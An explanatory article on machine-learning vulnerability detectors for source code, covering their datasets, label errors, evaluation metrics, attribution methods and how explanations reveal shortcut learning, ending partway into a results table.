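# Using explanations to find how a machine-learning vulnerability detector errs

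## Vulnerability detectors, their errors and how their predictions are explained

A machine-learning vulnerability detector predicts whether a piece of source code, usually a single function, is vulnerable. Rule-based tools search code for patterns that experts have written down, whereas a detector learns its patterns from thousands of labelled examples. Experts don't have to write the rules, but when the detector misses a flaw or raises a false alarm, there is no written rule to check. Most explanation methods mark the parts of the code that influenced a prediction, to help a person work out why the detector erred or whether a correct prediction had anything to do with the flaw.

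### What a vulnerability looks like

Ganz (2023), in *Software Defect Localization Using Explainable Deep Learning*, defines a vulnerability as a software defect that lets an adversary violate a security goal, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability, through a specific input. This C function has one:

```c
1  void greet(const char *name) {
2      char buf[16];
3      strcpy(buf, name);
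4      printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
5  }
```

The buffer `buf` holds 16 bytes. `strcpy` copies characters from `name` until it reaches the zero byte that ends the string, however long the string is. A name of 16 characters or more therefore overwrites the memory after the buffer, which can crash the program or let an attacker take it over. Checking the length before the copy prevents this: `if (strlen(name) >= sizeof(buf)) return;`.

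The root cause, meaning the operation or missing check that makes the code vulnerable, is right next to the damage here, but often the two are further apart. In *Hunting for Truth*, Ganz, Rall and colleagues describe a flaw in the XML library libxml2 in which a length counter overflows in one function, a second function then reserves too little memory, and the program crashes only at a copy several lines further down. The flaw is listed as CVE-2016-1834 in CVE, the public catalogue of individual vulnerabilities. A companion list, CWE, sorts vulnerabilities into types such as "stack-based buffer overflow".

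### From code to a probability

A detector is a function *f* that maps a piece of code *x* to a probability, P(vulnerable | *x*). It flags the code as vulnerable if this probability is above a threshold, often 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the probabilities fit the labels of the training examples as closely as possible. Some errors will remain however the model is trained, because whether a program is vulnerable is undecidable in general. Ganz notes that no static tool, learned or rule-based, can be right about every program.

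Token-based detectors treat code as a sequence of text fragments called tokens. Common words stay whole and rare ones are split, so the function name `unPremulSkImageToPremul` becomes eight tokens. Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022) built the best-known example, LineVul, on CodeBERT, a language model pre-trained on 20 gigabytes of code. They trained CodeBERT further on functions labelled vulnerable or clean.

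Graph-based detectors represent a program's structure as a graph. In *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019), the nodes are pieces of code, and the edges record the syntax tree, the order in which statements can run (control flow), which statements read or write the same variable (data flow) and the order of the tokens. The network gives each node a vector of numbers, updates it several times using the neighbouring nodes' vectors, and then combines all the nodes into one prediction. ReVeal, from *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020), uses a similar graph, balances the two classes in the training data and adds a penalty that pushes vulnerable and clean functions apart. Graphs are useful in cases like one of that paper's examples, where a loop moves a pointer forward and a later line frees the memory at the pointer's new position. A data-flow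 edge joins the two lines directly, even if they are far apart in the text.

The third kind is a general language model that a user prompts with a function and a question. The model answers in text and may include reasons. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded, by giving them either two worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step.

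Looking at one function at a time can make a detector less accurate. Sejfia and Shafiq (2024), in *Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection*, studied ReVeal, LineVul and a third detector on flaws that span several units of code, and found that accuracy dropped significantly. The libxml2 flaw is of this kind, because neither function looks obviously wrong without the other.

### Where the labels come from

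A vulnerability detector can only be as good as the labels it learns from, and researchers use the same labels to evaluate it. Four datasets appear repeatedly in work on explaining detectors' predictions.

SARD, a collection hosted by the US standards institute NIST, consists mostly of short generated programs. Black's *A Software Assurance Reference Dataset* describes programs with precisely located bugs, many of them paired with a "good" version in which the weakness is fixed. SARD includes the Juliet suite, which, according to NIST, the National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software wrote for testing static analysis tools. The labels are reliable because the flaws are there by design, but the code is far simpler than real software. Zhou and colleagues remark that some artificial examples contain the words "good" or "bad", which a model can learn instead of the flaw.

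The other three datasets draw on real projects and the commits (recorded code changes) that fixed their vulnerabilities. The basic method is to find a commit that fixed a vulnerability and label the old version of every function it changed as vulnerable. *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents BigVul, which covers 3,754 vulnerabilities and was built by following links from CVE entries to the fixing commits. For Devign's dataset, Zhou and colleagues filtered commits by security-related keywords, and four security researchers then spent 600 hours judging whether each commit fixed a vulnerability.

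A fixing commit rarely changes only the flawed code. Suppose a developer repairs `greet` by adding a parameter for the buffer's size, and so has to edit three functions that call it. The recipe now labels four functions vulnerable, though three were never flawed. Ding and colleagues found such knock-on edits, as well as flaws spread over several functions and changes unrelated to security, such as new spacing. Clean labels can also be wrong, because an unchanged function counts as clean even if nobody has checked it for flaws.

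Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset by merging BigVul with three similar collections and applying stricter labelling rules. A function keeps its vulnerable label only if it is the only one the commit changed or if the description in the US National Vulnerability Database names it. Naming the file is enough if the commit changed just one function there. They left out Devign's data because so many of its commits were unrelated to security.

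| Dataset | Code | Size | "Vulnerable" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARD | mostly generated programs | over 170,000 programs in Black's account | no comparable estimate |
| Devign (public part) | FFmpeg and QEMU | 22,361 functions, 45% labelled vulnerable | 24% |
| BigVul | 348 projects | 11,823 vulnerable, 253,096 clean functions | 25% |
| PrimeVul | 755 projects | 6,968 vulnerable, 228,800 clean functions | 86% (only function changed), 92% (database description) |

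For Devign and PrimeVul, the last column is based on samples of 50 functions per dataset or rule, which three annotators checked against the commit, the CVE entry and the developers' discussions. The BigVul figure comes from an earlier check by other researchers. With samples of 50, the difference between 86% and 92% is three functions and means little, but the difference between 25% and 86% is large enough to matter. The stricter rules also exclude most fixes that touch several functions, unless the database names the vulnerable one, so PrimeVul probably under-represents flaws that span functions.

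BigVul includes labelled vulnerable lines, which are the lines a dataset marks as the flaw, usually those changed by the fix. In the version that Fu and Tantithamthavorn used, they make up 7% of the lines in the median vulnerable function. PrimeVul includes 5,480 counterfactual pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its patched version, which share at least 80% of their text. A detector that relies on a function's general appearance will make the same prediction for both versions.

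### Counting the errors

A detector produces a false positive when it flags a clean function and a false negative when it fails to flag a vulnerable one. In a hypothetical example, a detector checks 1,000 functions, 20 of which are vulnerable.

| | Flagged as vulnerable | Passed as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable (20) | 12 true positives | 8 false negatives |
| Clean (980) | 18 false positives | 962 true negatives |

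Its accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 974 out of 1,000, or 97.4%. That sounds excellent until one notices that a program which passes everything as clean would score 98%. When flaws are rare, accuracy mostly counts the easy cases, and other measures do better:

- Precision is the share of alarms that are real: 12 / (12 + 18) = 40%.
- Recall is the share of flaws that the detector catches: 12 / (12 + 8) = 60%.
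- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.48.
- Balanced accuracy averages recall with the share of clean functions passed as clean: (60% + 98.2%) / 2 = 79.1%.

The program that passes everything gets an F1 of zero and a balanced accuracy of 50%, as it should.

Ding and colleagues also distrust F1, because it doesn't show whether a detector mostly raises false alarms or mostly misses flaws. Swapping the precision and recall above would leave F1 at 0.48, though a developer would notice the difference. They prefer to limit false alarms to 0.5% of clean functions and measure how many flaws the detector then misses. A version of CodeBERT that they trained and tested on BigVul had an F1 of 0.63, but it missed 82% of the vulnerable functions under this limit. When they trained and tested the same model on PrimeVul, its F1 was only 0.21.

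All of these measures assume that the dataset's labels are correct. Fu and Tantithamthavorn reported a recall of 0.86 for LineVul on BigVul, with an F1 of 0.91. If only a quarter of BigVul's vulnerable labels are correct, then out of every 100 functions with that label LineVul flagged 86, and at least 61 of those had no flaw of their own but were still counted as successes. Wrong labels can also make correct predictions count as errors, so anyone explaining a "false alarm" or a "miss" has to check first that it is one.

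### Scoring the parts of the input

Most explanations of trained classifiers are attributions, which score each part of the input by its influence on the prediction. Some methods need access to the model's weights and gradients, while others only need to run it.

Attention scores come almost free with models like CodeBERT. In each layer the model computes a table of weights,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

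where Q and K hold two sets of vectors derived from the tokens and d_k is the length of those vectors. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight of token *j* when the model updates its representation of token *i*. Every row adds up to one, so what sets a token apart is the weight it receives from the others. LineVul adds up each token's attention scores over all 12 layers. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, take a single layer and sum over its heads, which are parallel copies of the same calculation. Attention weights trace how the model mixes information between tokens. They do not reveal whether a token pushed the probability up or down.

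Gradients can be used to estimate how much each token influences a prediction. The gradient of the output with respect to a token measures how much the probability would move if the token's numerical representation changed slightly. The simplest method, saliency, uses the gradient's absolute size as the token's score, but it can miss influential inputs. For example, suppose a model has a single input *x*, and its output rises as 2*x* until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 1 the gradient is zero, so saliency gives the input a score of zero even though the whole prediction depends on it.

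Integrated gradients repairs this by starting from a neutral baseline *x'*, for example a sequence of padding tokens, and following the gradient all the way from there to the real input:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the actual code. The integral averages the gradient over that path, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the distance from the baseline to the code. In the toy model, with the baseline at 0, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the input gets a score of 1, which is how far the output rose. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the predictions for the code and the baseline. If a detector outputs 0.92 for `greet` and 0.10 for the padding, the scores sum to 0.82. For code,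 *x* consists of the vectors that represent the tokens, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for its vector's components. In practice, a program evaluates the gradient at a limited number of points along the path and takes a weighted sum. The analyst chooses the baseline, and different baselines can give different scores.

Another approach is to remove part of the input and run the detector again. If the output for `greet` falls from 0.92 to 0.35 without line 3, that line gets a score of 0.57. This works on any model, including one behind a paid interface. But code with parts removed may be unlike anything in the training data. Also, if either of two lines is enough to trigger the alarm, removing one at a time doesn't change the output, so both score zero.

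Some methods explain graph-based detectors' predictions by looking for a subgraph. GNNExplainer learns a mask over the edges of the program graph to find a small part that gives nearly the same prediction as the whole graph. The result is a connected piece of the program, which can be informative but rather broad. Fu and Tantithamthavorn show a function in which GNNExplainer picked out four lines, only one of which contained the flaw.

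### From tokens to lines

Nobody reviews code token by token, so the scores have to become scores for lines. Line relevance is the sum of the attribution scores of a line's tokens. With invented scores, line 3 of `greet` works out as follows: `strcpy` 0.30, `(` 0.02, `buf` 0.10, `,` 0.01, `name` 0.12, `)` 0.01 and `;` 0.02, which makes 0.58. Doing the same for the whole function gives:

| Line | Tokens | Highest token score | Line relevance | Rescaled |
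|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 `void greet(const char *name) {` | 9 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 2 `char buf[16];` | 6 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 3 `strcpy(buf, name);` | 7 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 4 `printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);` | 15 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 5 `}` | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The last column shows each value divided by the largest one. Pintore and colleagues also rescale line relevance to between 0 and 1, because different methods produce scores of very different sizes.

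The harmless `printf` line ranks highest, even though `strcpy` is by far the highest-scoring token. No token in the `printf` line scores above 0.06, but the greeting splits into many tokens and their small scores add up. A long line can rank first on length alone, so the token scores are worth checking before concluding that a detector relied on the wrong line. Ganz and colleagues show three explanation methods marking different lines for the same prediction, so the choice of method also matters.

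### Reasons in words

A prompted language model can also write out its reasons, such as "the function copies `name` into a 16-byte buffer without checking its length". Such an explanation may mention a missing check, which scores on existing tokens cannot do, and developers can read it without training. However, the model generates the explanation by the same process as the verdict, and nothing in that process guarantees that the stated reason produced the verdict.

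## When a correct prediction is right for the wrong reason

CVE-2014-2020 is a bug in PHP's Zend engine, the program that runs PHP code. The engine converts a value to a number without checking what type the value has, an error known as type confusion. Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Promises*, gave the flawed function to LineVul. Slightly simplified, the relevant part looks like this:

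```c
1  float matrix[3][3] = {{0,0,0}, {0,0,0}, {0,0,0}};
2  if (zend_hash_index_find(..., &item) == SUCCESS) {
3      convert_to_double(*item);
4      matrix[i][j] = (float)Z_DVAL_PP(item);
5  }
```

Line 2 fetches a value from a hash table, and line 3 converts it without a type check. LineVul correctly flagged the function, but the line with the most attention was line 1, which only fills a matrix with zeros.

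The tokens that stood out in line 1 were `float`, `{{` and `}}`. In the training data, they occur together in 198 vulnerable functions and 67 clean ones. About 75% of functions with this combination are therefore labelled vulnerable, compared with about 7% of all functions in the dataset. A model that learns this pattern will often be right, even though zero-filled matrices are harmless.

Imgrund and colleagues then rewrote the code without fixing the bug. They broke lines in different places and wrote the matrix size as `3 & 0xF`, which still equals 3. LineVul now classified the function as not vulnerable. So the missing type check was not enough for LineVul to flag the function, and something in the way the original code was written must have contributed.

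The matrix is the obvious explanation for LineVul's output, but the rewrite changed several other things too. For example, it turned each `0` into `0o0`, a notation that standard C did not allow at the time, so the code's unusual appearance may have affected the output instead.

### Three definitions

Researchers use "right for the wrong reason" for at least three different failures:

- Wrong lines: the lines with the highest relevance are not the labelled vulnerable lines.
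- No dependence on the flaw: the detector would still flag the function if somebody removed the flaw.
- Wrong stated cause: a language model correctly answers "vulnerable" but names something other than the root cause.

These often occur together but can occur separately, as the `greet` function shows. It copies a name into a 16-byte buffer with `strcpy` on line 3. The four hypothetical detectors below all flag `greet`.

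| How the detector works | Most relevant line | Stated cause | Verdict once the length check is in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every function that contains `strcpy` | 3 (the flaw) | none | still vulnerable |
| Compares the buffer's size with the possible length of the copy | 2 (the buffer's declaration) | none | clean |
| Language model that flags any C function with a pointer | unknown | unchecked `strcpy` (correct) | still vulnerable |
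| Language model that reacts to the missing check but describes it badly | unknown | unsafe `printf` (wrong) | clean |

The detector that counts `strcpy` calls points to exactly the right line, but it would also flag safe code that calls `strcpy`. The detector that compares sizes can tell safe code from vulnerable code, even though the line it points to is counted as wrong.

Dependence on the flaw is therefore the best definition, because it concerns the detector's behaviour, while the other two concern an explanation that may be inaccurate. Let *x* be a vulnerable function that the detector flags, and let *x*⁻ be the same function after an edit that removes the flaw. The prediction for *x* is right for the wrong reason if the detector also flags *x*⁻.

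The Zend example is incomplete by this definition. The rewrite was a flaw-preserving edit, and LineVul stopped flagging the function, so the flaw is not sufficient for an alarm. It may still be necessary. Perhaps LineVul flags the function only when it finds both a zero-filled matrix and an unchecked conversion, in which case adding the type check would also remove the alarm. Imgrund and colleagues don't report a prediction for the repaired function, so the example shows that LineVul relied on something irrelevant, but not whether it also relied on the flaw.

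In their experiments, reformatting the test code made CodeT5+, a language model for code, much worse at telling vulnerable functions from clean ones, but barely affected its ranking of the lines. They suggest that the model attends to the correct parts of the code but makes the wrong predictions from them.

### Lucky guesses, overfitting and wrong labels

A detector that flagged functions at random would sometimes be right, but it would score no better than chance. A shortcut repeatedly produces correct predictions as long as new code resembles the training data, so the detector scores well and the shortcut is harder to notice than guessing.

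Shortcuts also differ from ordinary overfitting, where a model memorises details of its training examples and then does badly on functions it has not seen. Researchers detect overfitting by testing the model on data held back from training. This test doesn't detect a shortcut, because the training and test functions usually come from the same dataset. If zero-filled matrices are associated with the label "vulnerable" in the training data, they probably are in the test data too.

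When copies of the same sample land in both the training and test data, a model can get the test copy right from memory, and the test score won't show this. Chakraborty and colleagues counted duplicates in the data behind several detectors, including VulDeePecker, a neural network from 2018 that reads short excerpts of code. Its preprocessing replaces most names with placeholders such as `VAR0`, which can make different excerpts identical. After this step, 67% of the samples were duplicates. Two sets of real-world functions contained under 1% duplicates before preprocessing.

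When a function is wrongly labelled vulnerable, a prediction that matches the label looks correct but is a false alarm. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, measured how common such labels are. They drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul, a 2023 collection that also relies on fixing commits. Two security researchers independently read each function and its fix. They agreed on 82% of the functions and settled the others by discussion.

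Only 39 of the BigVul functions, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul were the source of a vulnerability. The first two figures are higher than the roughly one in four that earlier checks found, which suggests that even experts disagree about what counts as the source. Of the 61 wrong labels in BigVul, 29 came from knock-on edits.

A harmless function mislabelled as vulnerable has no relevant line, so an irrelevant line at the top of the ranking is weak evidence that the model relies on a shortcut. Wrong labels may also lead the model to learn shortcuts, because it can only separate harmless functions from other harmless functions by features unrelated to security.

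### Flaws without a line of their own

The Zend bug is a missing type check, so it has no tokens to score. A fix that inserts a check may also leave every old line unchanged, in which case a dataset that labels only changed lines would label none of the vulnerable code. An annotator can pick lines by hand, as Imgrund and colleagues did when they placed the flaw at the lookup and the conversion, but someone else might reasonably choose only the conversion. Testing for dependence avoids this choice, because it involves inserting the type check and running the detector again to see whether the alarm goes away.

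Code can also contain a check that has no effect. Chakraborty and colleagues print part of the code behind CVE-2020-8597, a buffer overflow in a Linux networking program. The function receives a message of `len` bytes, skips the first `vallen` bytes and copies the rest into a buffer called `rhostname`. It first rejects any message in which `vallen` is larger than `len`. It then tests whether `vallen` is at least `len` plus the size of the buffer, which the first test has already made impossible. The branch meant to prevent an overflow therefore never runs, and a long message overflows the buffer. The fix compares `len - vallen`, the number of bytes left to copy, with the buffer's size.

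A detector that treats a size check as a sign of safety would miss this bug. One that flags the function because it handles network messages would be right, but it would also flag the repaired version, which differs by a single condition.

Other flaws involve lines in more than one place. In the libxml2 bug, a counter overflows in one function and the crash happens in another. Risse and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which about a quarter of the vulnerabilities manifested in a different function from the one that was fixed. A detector that gives high relevance to the crash site may have found a real part of the flaw, but it will look wrong if the labelled lines are those of the fix.

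In an FFmpeg function from Chakraborty and colleagues' paper, the flaw is on line 20, which reads data into a buffer. A graph-based model flagged the function and gave the most weight to lines 3, 7 and 19. None of these lines contains the flaw, but each shares a variable with line 20, and the paper presents the prediction as an example of a model using meaningful connections in the code.

That is plausible, and anyone who only compared line numbers would miss it. But sharing a variable is an easy standard to meet. Other lines in the function also use these variables, including one that sets how many bytes line 20 will read. If any connected line counts as a good reason, a prediction about a short function can hardly have a bad one. Repairing line 20 and rerunning the model would be a better test.

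### Risky calls as evidence

A definition of "wrong reason" also has to account for code that is risky in general but not in the case at hand. `memcpy` copies as many bytes as the programmer asks for, whether or not they fit. Many buffer overflows involve it, but much safe code uses it too.

Pintore and colleagues describe a CodeBERT model, trained on Devign, that correctly flagged a function with an unsafe `strcpy`. The model gave high relevance to several other lines, including a `memcpy` further down. The researchers found that `memcpy` appears in 766 of Devign's 10,018 vulnerable training functions and `strcpy` in only 36. They think the model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities, which they call a spurious correlation.

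The counts alone don't show whether `memcpy` helps predict the label, because they cover only vulnerable functions. `memcpy` appears in 766 of those 10,018 functions, or 7.6%. If the same share of clean functions contain it, the call doesn't help predict the label. If only 3.8% of them do, the call doubles the odds that a function is vulnerable. The low count for `strcpy` is more informative, since a model trained on so few examples of it has had little chance to learn that `strcpy` is dangerous.

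Even if `memcpy` correlates with the label, it is arguably not a shortcut. A shortcut, such as the zero-filled matrix, has no bearing on whether code is vulnerable, whereas an unchecked `memcpy` can be the flaw itself. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* that the same correlation can be spurious for one purpose and a valid signal for another. A security team deciding which functions to review first can reasonably prioritize those that contain `memcpy`, but its presence is a poor reason to tell a developer that a particular function is vulnerable.

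The edit that removes the flaw distinguishes the two uses. A developer might repair the `strcpy` and leave the safe `memcpy` alone. If the detector still flags the function, its original prediction was right for the wrong reason, even though the feature behind it was reasonable to notice.

### Functions that need their callers

The hardest case is a function whose text doesn't show whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues give an example from TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library. The function splits its input into `num_splits` equal parts and computes `input_size % num_splits` to check that the input divides evenly. If `num_splits` is zero, the program crashes. Whether it can be zero depends on the code that calls the function, which the detector never sees.

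Two researchers examined all 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable and found that none contained enough information on its own to establish the flaw. They usually also needed to know about other functions that the code called (43% to 52% of cases, depending on the dataset) or the arguments it received (40% to 47%). The few remaining cases depended on type declarations, global definitions or the system running the program.

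They also took 90 functions labelled clean and tried to invent surrounding code that would make each one vulnerable, and succeeded for 82. Of the 81 papers they surveyed from leading venues between 2020 and 2024, 88% define vulnerability detection as a decision about a single function, so most published detectors face this problem.

The standard is strict enough that even `greet` would count as dependent on context, because it is harmless if every caller passes a short name. A security reviewer who saw `greet` alone would still rightly object to it. The finding that all 151 functions need context therefore means that a function's text rarely proves the whole program vulnerable, and some of the flaws may still be visible in the function alone.

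A function-level detector can still have a good reason for its prediction, as long as the reason is conditional. "This code divides by a parameter that it never compares with zero" is true whatever the callers do. Researchers in static analysis, which examines programs without running them, call such a defect a latent bug, as opposed to a manifest bug, which needs no assumption about the callers. Adding a test for zero at the top of the function helps show whether a detector has recognised the latent bug, because the alarm should then disappear. If it does, the detector had the right reason as far as the function goes, but its prediction about the whole program assumed that no caller checks the value.

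It is odd that detectors score so well when a function's text so rarely shows whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only the number of times each word occurs in a function, with no information about word order or code structure. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares its F1 with that of the best detectors they found in the literature. The last column gives the F1 of a program that flags every function, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset.

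| Dataset | Word counts only | Best published detector | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

On BigVul, word counts alone score within 0.1 of the best detector, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model understands vulnerabilities. Word counts also come close to the published detectors' F1 on Devign, but flagging everything does almost as well, so accuracy is a more useful measure there. Word counts reach 63% accuracy, the best detector reaches 68%, and calling everything clean reaches 52%. On DiverseVul, word counts were nearly useless, so the published detector must have used something else.

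Risse and colleagues showed that a model could reach high scores by relying on shortcuts, but they acknowledge that they did not prove published detectors do so. Some word counts are also relevant to vulnerabilities, since they include calls to functions such as `memcpy`, which can overflow a buffer. One has to examine a particular detector to find out what it relies on.

### How explanations exposed the problem

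Researchers had begun to do this several years earlier. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) compared six explanation methods on four security systems. Three detected malware, and the fourth was VulDeePecker. Their version of VulDeePecker had an F1 of 0.82, which did not suggest a problem.

Many of the tokens that the explanations highlighted were semicolons, brackets and equality signs, which appear in practically all C code. Warnecke and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting. They also noticed that VulDeePecker's preprocessing cut away essential code. In one excerpt, it kept only the size from the line that set up the destination buffer.

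For the same excerpt, the explanation highlighted the placeholders `INT0` and `INT1`, which stood for buffer sizes of 50 and 100 characters. The network received these placeholders instead of the numbers, so it could not have compared the sizes. An analyst who looks at the original code might mistakenly conclude that it detected the overflow by comparing them. In all four systems, Warnecke and colleagues found features unrelated to security that contributed strongly to predictions.

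Arp and colleagues examined VulDeePecker's data, which had 39,757 excerpts, 26% of them labelled vulnerable. Some buffer sizes occurred almost only in clean code. Of the 116 buffers with a size of 32, 115 were in clean excerpts, as were 96 of the 100 buffers with a size of 1,024. A model could use these sizes as a shortcut.

VulDeePecker probably didn't use these buffer sizes, because they are rare and the placeholders hide them. The sizes prove that the dataset contains artefacts, but they don't explain the network's good scores.

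They also examined the network itself by scoring every token in the training set with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until each input token has a share. `INT1` was among the ten highest-scoring tokens in 71% of excerpts, the opening parenthesis in 61% and the asterisk in 47%.

Some of this could be chance. VulDeePecker's excerpts have at most 50 tokens, and an excerpt with many function calls contains several opening parentheses. If there are four of them among 50 tokens, ten tokens picked at random will include at least one with probability

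$$1 - \frac{40 \cdot 39 \cdot 38 \cdot 37}{50 \cdot 49 \cdot 48 \cdot 47} \approx 0.60$$

which is almost exactly the rate in the study. The result for `INT1` is harder to dismiss, because it would have to occur about five times in a typical excerpt to reach 71% by chance. A count of important tokens needs a comparison with how common the tokens are, or it will mostly list punctuation.

As a cross-check, Arp and colleagues trained a simpler model, a linear classifier, on groups of three neighbouring tokens, with no information about where each group appeared in the excerpt. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.9%, it caught 96% of the vulnerable excerpts, compared with 82% for VulDeePecker, and it had about one eighteenth as many parameters. They conclude that VulDeePecker probably combines telltale tokens and makes little use of their order. Like the word counts, this evidence is indirect,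 because it shows that short groups of tokens are enough for a good score but not what VulDeePecker itself used.

The preprocessing supports a firmer conclusion that doesn't depend on any explanation method. After truncation and the replacement of numbers, some excerpts no longer contained the length of the string or the size of the buffer, so nobody could tell from them whether the string fitted. If VulDeePecker classified such an excerpt correctly, its prediction cannot have depended on the flaw.

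Chakraborty and colleagues extended the question to four detectors: VulDeePecker, its successor SySeVR, a model by Russell and colleagues, and Devign. They first ran the trained detectors on code from Chromium, Debian, FFmpeg and QEMU. On average, F1 was 73% lower than in the original papers. VulDeePecker's precision on the Chromium and Debian functions was 11%, compared with the published 87%. Retraining on the new data helped only a little, leaving average F1 54% below the published level.

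To find out why, they scored the importance of each token with LEMNA, a method that approximates a detector's behaviour around one input with a mixture of simple linear models. In one function that Russell and colleagues' model correctly flagged, the dataset places the flaw in three `sprintf` calls, but the most important tokens were in lines 2 and 3, before any of those calls. They report similar behaviour in the other token-based detectors.

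The function in this example may well be safe. Its label comes from the Draper dataset, whose creators used static analysis tools to decide which functions were vulnerable, and Chakraborty and colleagues themselves criticise such labels because the tools raise many false alarms. Each of the three calls writes a short fixed text, such as "Ethernet", into a buffer that the caller provides, which is dangerous only if the buffer is tiny. If the function is safe, the label and the model's prediction are both wrong, and there was no right reason for the model to find. The drop in F1 on new code is better evidence that the detectors had learned peculiarities of their training data, although it doesn't identify those peculiarities.

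### From single examples to patterns

A researcher who shows one telling explanation has usually looked at many, and a reader can't know how typical it is. In *Explainability-based Debugging of Machine Learning for Vulnerability Discovery*, Sotgiu, Pintor and Biggio (2022) object to examining examples one by one and propose a systematic method that uses the results of explanation techniques to reveal problems in a model's design and training. They applied it to a CodeBERT model on the Devign dataset and found that the model performed impressively, but spurious correlations consistently steered its decisions.

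One simple way to pool explanations is to average a token's influence over all the functions that contain it. If *D*ₜ is the set of functions with token *t*, and *r*ᵢ(*x*) is the attribution score of the token at position *i* in function *x*, the average is

$$\bar r(t) = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x \in D_t}\;\sum_{i:\,x_i = t} r_i(x)$$

This requires signed scores, where positive means "towards vulnerable", which rules out raw attention. Averaging each token's score separately for vulnerable and clean functions also helps. Suppose `{{` averages +0.08 in vulnerable functions and +0.07 in clean ones. It then raises the prediction by about the same amount whether or not there is a flaw, as one would expect of a shortcut. If `strcpy` averages +0.30 in vulnerable functions and +0.05 in clean ones, the model seems to use the code around the call.

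Averages like these can reveal a suspicious token that nobody would have thought to look for, and they show how many functions it affects. But a token that raises the score in half of the functions and lowers it in the other half averages out to zero. Averages also miss combinations of tokens. The Zend example may depend on one, since `float`, `{{` and `}}` are each ordinary, and the 198 vulnerable functions are those that contain all three. To find such a combination, a pooled analysis has to count pairs and triples of tokens, which far outnumber single tokens.

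A pattern across a dataset does not show why a model flagged a particular function. A model may tend to predict "vulnerable" when a function calls `memcpy`, yet have flagged one such function because of a missing check. For repairing the training data, however, the pattern is more useful than the individual case. *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* looks for such patterns in LineVul, using integrated gradients to identify biases in the dataset and limitations of the model, with the aim of improving its predictions.

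## Comparing the lines that drove a prediction with the vulnerable lines

Averaging attribution scores over a dataset shows which tokens influence a detector, but a person still has to judge whether those tokens are related to the flaws. If the dataset labels the vulnerable lines, a program can approximate this judgement by measuring how much the lines with high relevance overlap with the labelled ones. Researchers can then examine thousands of predictions instead of a handful, provided they know how much overlap to expect by chance.

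### Detection Alignment

Pintore and colleagues propose a measure of this overlap called Detection Alignment. For one function, the calculation has three steps:

1. Take the line relevance of each line *l*, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as *r*ₗ.
2. Set *g*ₗ to 1 if the dataset labels line *l* as vulnerable and to 0 otherwise.
3. Divide the overlap of the two sets of values by their union:

$$DA = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

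This is a soft version of the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of items in either. In the soft version, a line can belong partly to the set of relevant lines. For a labelled line, the smaller of the two values is its relevance and the larger is 1. For any other line, the smaller value is 0 and the larger is its relevance. The formula therefore simplifies to

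$$DA = \frac{\text{relevance of the labelled lines}}{\text{number of labelled lines} + \text{relevance of the other lines}}$$

In the `greet` function, the flaw on line 3 had a rescaled relevance of 0.95, and the other four lines had 0.33, 0.48, 1.00 and 0.03, which sum to 1.84. The alignment is 0.95 / (1 + 1.84) = 0.33.

Pintore and colleagues work through the function with the unsafe `strcpy`, which a CodeBERT model trained on Devign correctly flagged. The labelled line, 14, had a relevance of 0.3538, and the other lines' relevance totalled 7.3921. The alignment is therefore 0.3538 / 8.3921, or about 0.042. Lines 1, 15, 17, 18 and 19 had high relevance, including the `memcpy` on line 18. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities. The alignment shows that line 14 had little relevance, but it isn't evidence of why.

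A detector's overall score is the average over all vulnerable functions in the test set, with missed functions counted as 0. The same model missed `arm_dma_alloc`, one of the paper's examples. Pintore and colleagues attribute the function's score of 0 to the high relevance of line 8, when the flaw is on line 4. But under their rule, the function would have scored 0 even if line 4 had ranked first.

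### Nine detectors on BigVul

Pintore and colleagues tested CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small, another language model for code. They trained each model separately on BigVul, Devign and PrimeVul, and tested the nine resulting detectors on 18,864 BigVul functions. They calculated relevance using first-layer attention, last-layer attention, integrated gradients, and AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for models with attention.

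| Trained on | Model | F1 | First-layer attention | Last-layer attention | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
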